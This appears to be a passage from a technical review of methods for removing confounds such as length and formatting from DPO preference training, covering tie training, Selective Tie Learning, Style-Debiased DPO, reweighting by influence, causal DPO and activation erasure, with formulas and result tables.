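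Topic causes the same problem, as with the bold text that was balanced overall but not within maths or code. Developers therefore have to counterbalance within each topic, which multiplies the number of combinations by the number of topics. Ten topics and three two-valued confounds give 80 combinations.

Exact matching avoids this, because a property that is the same in both halves of every pair is also balanced within every topic and combination. So it makes sense to match whatever can be held fixed, such as the question, the author and the approximate length. Counterbalancing is then needed only for properties that have to differ, such as the answer letter or which version the author wrote first.

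## Can training or estimation correct for confounds left in the data?

If a confound remains in the data, a developer can add examples that teach the model to ignore it, change the weight or label of existing pairs, alter the loss, or edit activations after training. Length penalties are one such method, but they correct only for length. A developer can't tell from preference labels alone which differences matter, so every method needs extra information.

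### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose tie training to shrink the weight that DPO gives to a confound. It has three steps:

1. Find or build two responses to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in a confound. This pair is a tie.
2. Flip a coin to decide which response to label as chosen.
3. Add the tie to the ordinary preference pairs and train with the usual DPO loss.

For the jacket question, a tie could consist of a polite reply of 30 words and an equally polite one of 15.

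Training with DPO on random labels can reduce a model's preference for longer replies, because DPO makes larger updates when the label disagrees with the model's ranking. Suppose the model favours the longer reply by a margin of 1, and a coin flip decides which reply is labelled as preferred. If the longer reply is labelled as preferred, DPO raises the weight on length with a strength of $1-\sigma(1)$, or 0.27. If the shorter one is, DPO lowers that weight with a strength of 0.73. On average the weight falls until the margin reaches 0, where both strengths are 0.5.

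In the log-linear model, the DPO gradient for a pair is a multiple of the difference between the two responses' features. The responses in a tie have the same concept features, so the concept's part of the gradient is zero. Averaged over both labels, the gradient for the confound weights $\tilde\theta_s$ is:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d, \qquad m = \beta\,\tilde\theta_s\cdot d$$

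Here $d$ is the difference in confound features and $m$ is the model's margin on the tie. Descending this gradient always moves the margin towards zero.

The concept's weight can still change, because DPO continues to fit the ordinary pairs. If ties make up a share $t$ of the data, linearised DPO settles at:

$$\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\Big(\Sigma + \frac{t}{1-t}\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\Big)^{-1}\mu$$

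The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$ is zero except in its confound entries. The table uses the earlier example with one concept and one confound, and adds 30% ties. The average squared confound difference is 5 in the ties and 1 in the ordinary pairs. As before, the weights omit the factor $2/\beta$.

| Confound's mean difference | Confound weight, no ties | Confound weight, 30% ties | Concept weight, no ties | Concept weight, 30% ties |
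|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.286 | −0.083 | 0.571 | 0.521 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.083 | 0.429 | 0.479 |

The ties shrink the confound's weight by 71% whether it is positive or negative, so they would also help a model that has learned to penalise length. The concept's weight moves towards 0.5, the value DPO would give it if there were no confound. Some confound weight remains unless every pair is a tie, and a dataset of only ties would teach the model nothing about the concept.

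### Tests of tie training

In linear models with five concept features and five confounds, the confound weights shrank about as much as the theory predicts, to roughly a third of their original size with 30% ties. In a separate test, "near-ties" whose responses also differed slightly in the concept had much the same effect, so the two responses don't have to match exactly on the concept.

Moya and colleagues then hid the features from a small neural network by mixing them together. Without ties, its accuracy on pairs whose confounds favoured the worse item stayed near 25%, even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With 25% ties, it rose to about 70%. They also report that ties cut the accuracy gap between these pairs and pairs whose confounds favoured the better item from about 70 percentage points to 45. But a 45-point gap means that accuracy on the harder pairs is at most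 55%, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% result. The two tests may have used different mixtures of pairs.

The language model test used the hotel-booking task in which irrelevant details were correlated with quality during training. The researchers made ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal quality, then giving one the best value for every irrelevant detail and the other the worst. In a second kind of tie, the hotels differed little in those details. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases.

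| Training data | Details track quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie add the same amount of data, so extra training can't explain the gap of nearly 10 points between them in the last column. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties raised accuracy on reversed details by 11.4 points, and increasing the share to 50% added only another 10.9. Accuracy still fell when the details stopped tracking quality, so the ties probably did not remove all of the model's reliance on the details.

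These ties were easy to make because the researchers had generated the hotels and knew the formula for their quality. For real data, Moya and colleagues suggest making ties by editing a known confound, varying several suspected ones without changing the content, or pairing responses from different prompts. The evidence for the last option is weak, because Liu and colleagues' response-swapping method included such ties and leaving them out barely changed its results.

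### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same implicit reward, because $\tanh(0)=0$. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore first trains a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs, measures its margin on each candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. It then trains a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

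Ties with larger margins give a stronger push, since the factor $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$ is 0.05 for a margin of 0.2 and 0.38 for a margin of 2. If the confounds vary in the ties as they do in ordinary pairs, the push is also more likely to reduce the model's overall reliance on confounds when the margin is large. A reduction isn't guaranteed for every tie, because DPO readjusts its other weights in response.

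The researchers tested the selected ties on data with the confounds reversed. In one task, the safer response in each pair was always the preferred one. It usually had more emojis than the other in training and fewer in the test.

| Task | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | About 300 |
| Neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels | 300 | 750 |
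| Emojis | 500 | 750 |

With 500 ties, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% for selected ties and 74.6% for random ones. On emojis, it was 68.4% for selected ties and 59.3% for random ones. Ranking ties by their estimated effect on the trained model takes more compute. It did about as well as ranking by margin on most tasks and worse on emojis.

This approach is riskier when some pairs treated as ties actually differ in quality. If an edit accidentally made a response worse, a good model would rightly have a large margin on that pair. Selecting by margin would then favour failed edits, and training on them with random labels would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by controlling the confounds themselves.

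### Reversing ties instead of flipping a coin

Some datasets already contain unmarked ties, pairs in which both answers are correct. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught models new facts by first training them on synthetic texts containing the facts, then applying DPO with a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, about two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. In the multiple-choice pairs, the rejected answers averaged 135 words, compared with 61 for the reference answers. DPO was therefore pushing the model away from many correct answers because of their style.

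Their method asks GPT-5 mini whether each rejected answer has the facts right. Pairs with a wrong answer keep their labels. If the answer is right, the method swaps the labels and multiplies that pair's loss by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong answer. Suppose two of five pairs differ in fact and three differ only in style. The weight is then 2/3, and the total push on style is:

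$$2\times 1 - 3\times\tfrac23 = 0$$

If coin flips decided the labels for the three ties, the ties would add nothing to this total on average, and the push of 2 from the other pairs would remain. Training on ties reduces the effect of that push but does not cancel it.

On AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for, standard DPO reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the new method raised it to 98.2%. The new method also beat standard DPO on two other models. Its gain on QuALITY is less certain. Accuracy was 56.2% before preference training. The average over three runs was 58.6% halfway through training, which the researchers report as the best result, but it fell to 56.8% by the end.

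Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge three gaps in the method:

- It guarantees that the style terms cancel only in the first update, averaged over the whole dataset.
- It removes the average style difference but not correlation leakage, the second route by which DPO learns a confound.
- It assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair, although the rejected answers vary widely in length.

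Training can bring back a style difference in the opposite direction. On QuALITY, the model's answers grew from an average of 28 words to 200 halfway through training and 382 at the end, when 14% exceeded 1,000 words. Many of the longest repeated the same sentence over and over. Yamamoto and Kawahara have not tried coin-flip labels on the same pairs, so it isn't known whether reversing ties works better than tie training.

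### Reweighting pairs by their effect

Another approach keeps the existing pairs but changes how much each one counts. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) did this for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, using 74,508 preference pairs.

They first estimated how each pair affects the model's performance on RM-Bench, a benchmark that gives every correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In "Easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in "Hard" ones the incorrect response does, and in "Normal" ones the styles match. This crossed design separates correctness from style.

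To estimate a pair's effect, the researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the training data well. If versions with a lower loss on the pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard comparisons, giving the pair more weight should improve performance on those comparisons. They then calculated the weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, and trained a new model with them. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the labels of those pairs.

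Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy on Normal comparisons, where style can't help, fell by 1.5 points, and the overall average hardly changed. The new model therefore relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

As a side effect, the method also lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on safety questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13. In these pairs, the difference in length coincided with one that mattered, since the longer response answered the question.

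Setting separate goals for each subject nearly eliminated the side effect. But it also reduced the gain on Hard comparisons to 10 points and increased the accuracy loss on a second benchmark from 1.4 points to 4.3.

Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on high-end B200 chips, although other models can reuse the weights. The weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model.

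### Adjusting for context

Some confounds come from the situation in which people made the comparisons. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, for example, the instructions asked people to focus on one goal or the other, which affected both the prompts they wrote and the responses they preferred. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to remove such effects with backdoor adjustment, a standard tool of causal inference. It estimates what people would prefer in each context $u$ and then averages over the contexts:

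$$\sum_u P(y_1 \text{ preferred}\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\,P(u)$$

This method works only if the developer has identified every factor that affects the labels and also affects the prompts or responses. On Reddit data with 18 communities, it would need 18 times as much compute as standard DPO, so Le and colleagues suggest sampling a few communities at a time.

They report better results than standard DPO, but their algorithm doesn't quite carry out the adjustment. The formula requires how people would judge a pair in every context, but each comparison has a label from only one. The algorithm inserts each context into the prompt in turn and trains towards the same label every time. If annotators preferred a refusal when focusing on harmlessness, the model also learns to prefer it when the prompt says "helpfulness". This teaches the model to ignore the stated context and doesn't show what people would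 have chosen in a different one.

The method isn't designed to correct for length or formatting either. These are properties of the responses being compared, so averaging over contexts doesn't remove their influence.

### Erasing a confound's direction

A developer can also leave the training alone and edit the model's activations. If a unit vector $q$ represents a confound, this formula removes the component of an activation $h$ along it:

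$$h' = h - (h\cdot q)\,q$$

Wang and colleagues describe two recent uses of this idea in reward models. Fein and colleagues (2026) documented several biases, including length and sycophancy, in five reward models. They used probes to find bias directions and projected them out, but only for biases that the models represent linearly. SteerRM, by Sun and colleagues (2026), uses sparse autoencoders to find features related to Markdown formatting and suppresses them when the model scores a response. Without retraining, SteerRM raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by up to 10.3 points in its main tests and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.5.

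Erasing a confound can also remove part of the concept. If the concept's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the confound's, erasing the confound shortens the concept's direction by 20%. The probe for the confound may also learn a direction that mixes in the concept, as Kumar and colleagues' probes for negation words did. The covariance projection for steering vectors reduces this risk by using examples of other concepts.

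### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What it changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Adds pairs with random labels | Equally good responses that differ in the confound |
| *Selective Tie Learning* | Chooses among ties | A pool of reliable ties and a model already trained with DPO |
| *Style-Debiased DPO* | Reverses and reweights existing ties | A judge of factual agreement and a consistent style difference |
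| *Patterning in Practice* | Reweights existing pairs | A benchmark in which the confound sometimes favours the worse response |
| Causal DPO | Averages the loss over contexts | A complete list of the contexts that affect the data |
| Erasing a direction | Edits activations | Examples labelled for the confound, or pairs that differ only in it |

Tie training is the most promising of these for confounds nobody has named. If annotators find many equally good responses that differ in various ways, training on them can weaken the model's reliance on any of those differences. *Style-Debiased DPO* also treats style as a whole, but it relies on the style difference being similar in every pair.

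### Who decides that two responses are equally good?

The main objection to tie training is that it relies on the annotators' judgement, which was already in doubt. If they favour long answers, they may also be wrong about which answers are equal.

Suppose a judge treats 100 extra words as worth 1 point of quality, so it calls a tie when one answer is 100 words longer but 1 point worse. Training on such ties pushes the model's margin to zero, so the model learns to make the same trade between length and quality as the judge. More generally, if the judge gives length a weight of $u$ relative to quality, perfect training on its ties would give the model the same relative weight. Tie training can therefore remove only the reliance on length that goes beyond the judge's own bias.

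Defenders of tie training can accept this, because the method is meant for cases in which the labels are right but the model has learned to predict them from a confound. It can also help when a developer can get careful judgements for only a few pairs. The developer could label most of the data quickly and have experts check several hundred ties. In the hotel experiment, making ties 10% of the data meant adding only about 560 to the 5,000 ordinary pairs. With expert-checked ties, the model could become less biased than the quick labels, though no less biased than the experts.

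Coin-flip labels also limit the damage from small errors. An annotator picking the better of two nearly equal answers may well be swayed by length. With a coin flip, the annotator decides only whether the pair is close enough to include. Moya and colleagues argue that near-ties are good enough if their differences in quality are small compared with their differences in confounds. They leave open how much error the method can tolerate.

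Yamamoto and Kawahara's data suggest that the errors could be large. When GPT-5 mini compared only the two answers, it classified about 11% of the rejected answers in the multiple-choice pairs as wrong. With access to the source text and a stricter scoring rule, it classified about 33% as wrong. So at least a fifth of the pairs were first counted as ties and then as factual differences. If such a pair were mistaken for a tie, tie training would teach the model to be indifferent between a right answer and a wrong one, while *Style-Debiased DPO* would train it to prefer the wrong one.

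A developer can sometimes avoid the judgement by making an edit that is very unlikely to affect quality, such as removing decorative emojis, but this works only for confounds the developer already knows about. For other confounds, a useful test would be to collect ties from ordinary annotators, train on them, and have experts check whether the model's remaining errors favour longer or more heavily formatted answers.
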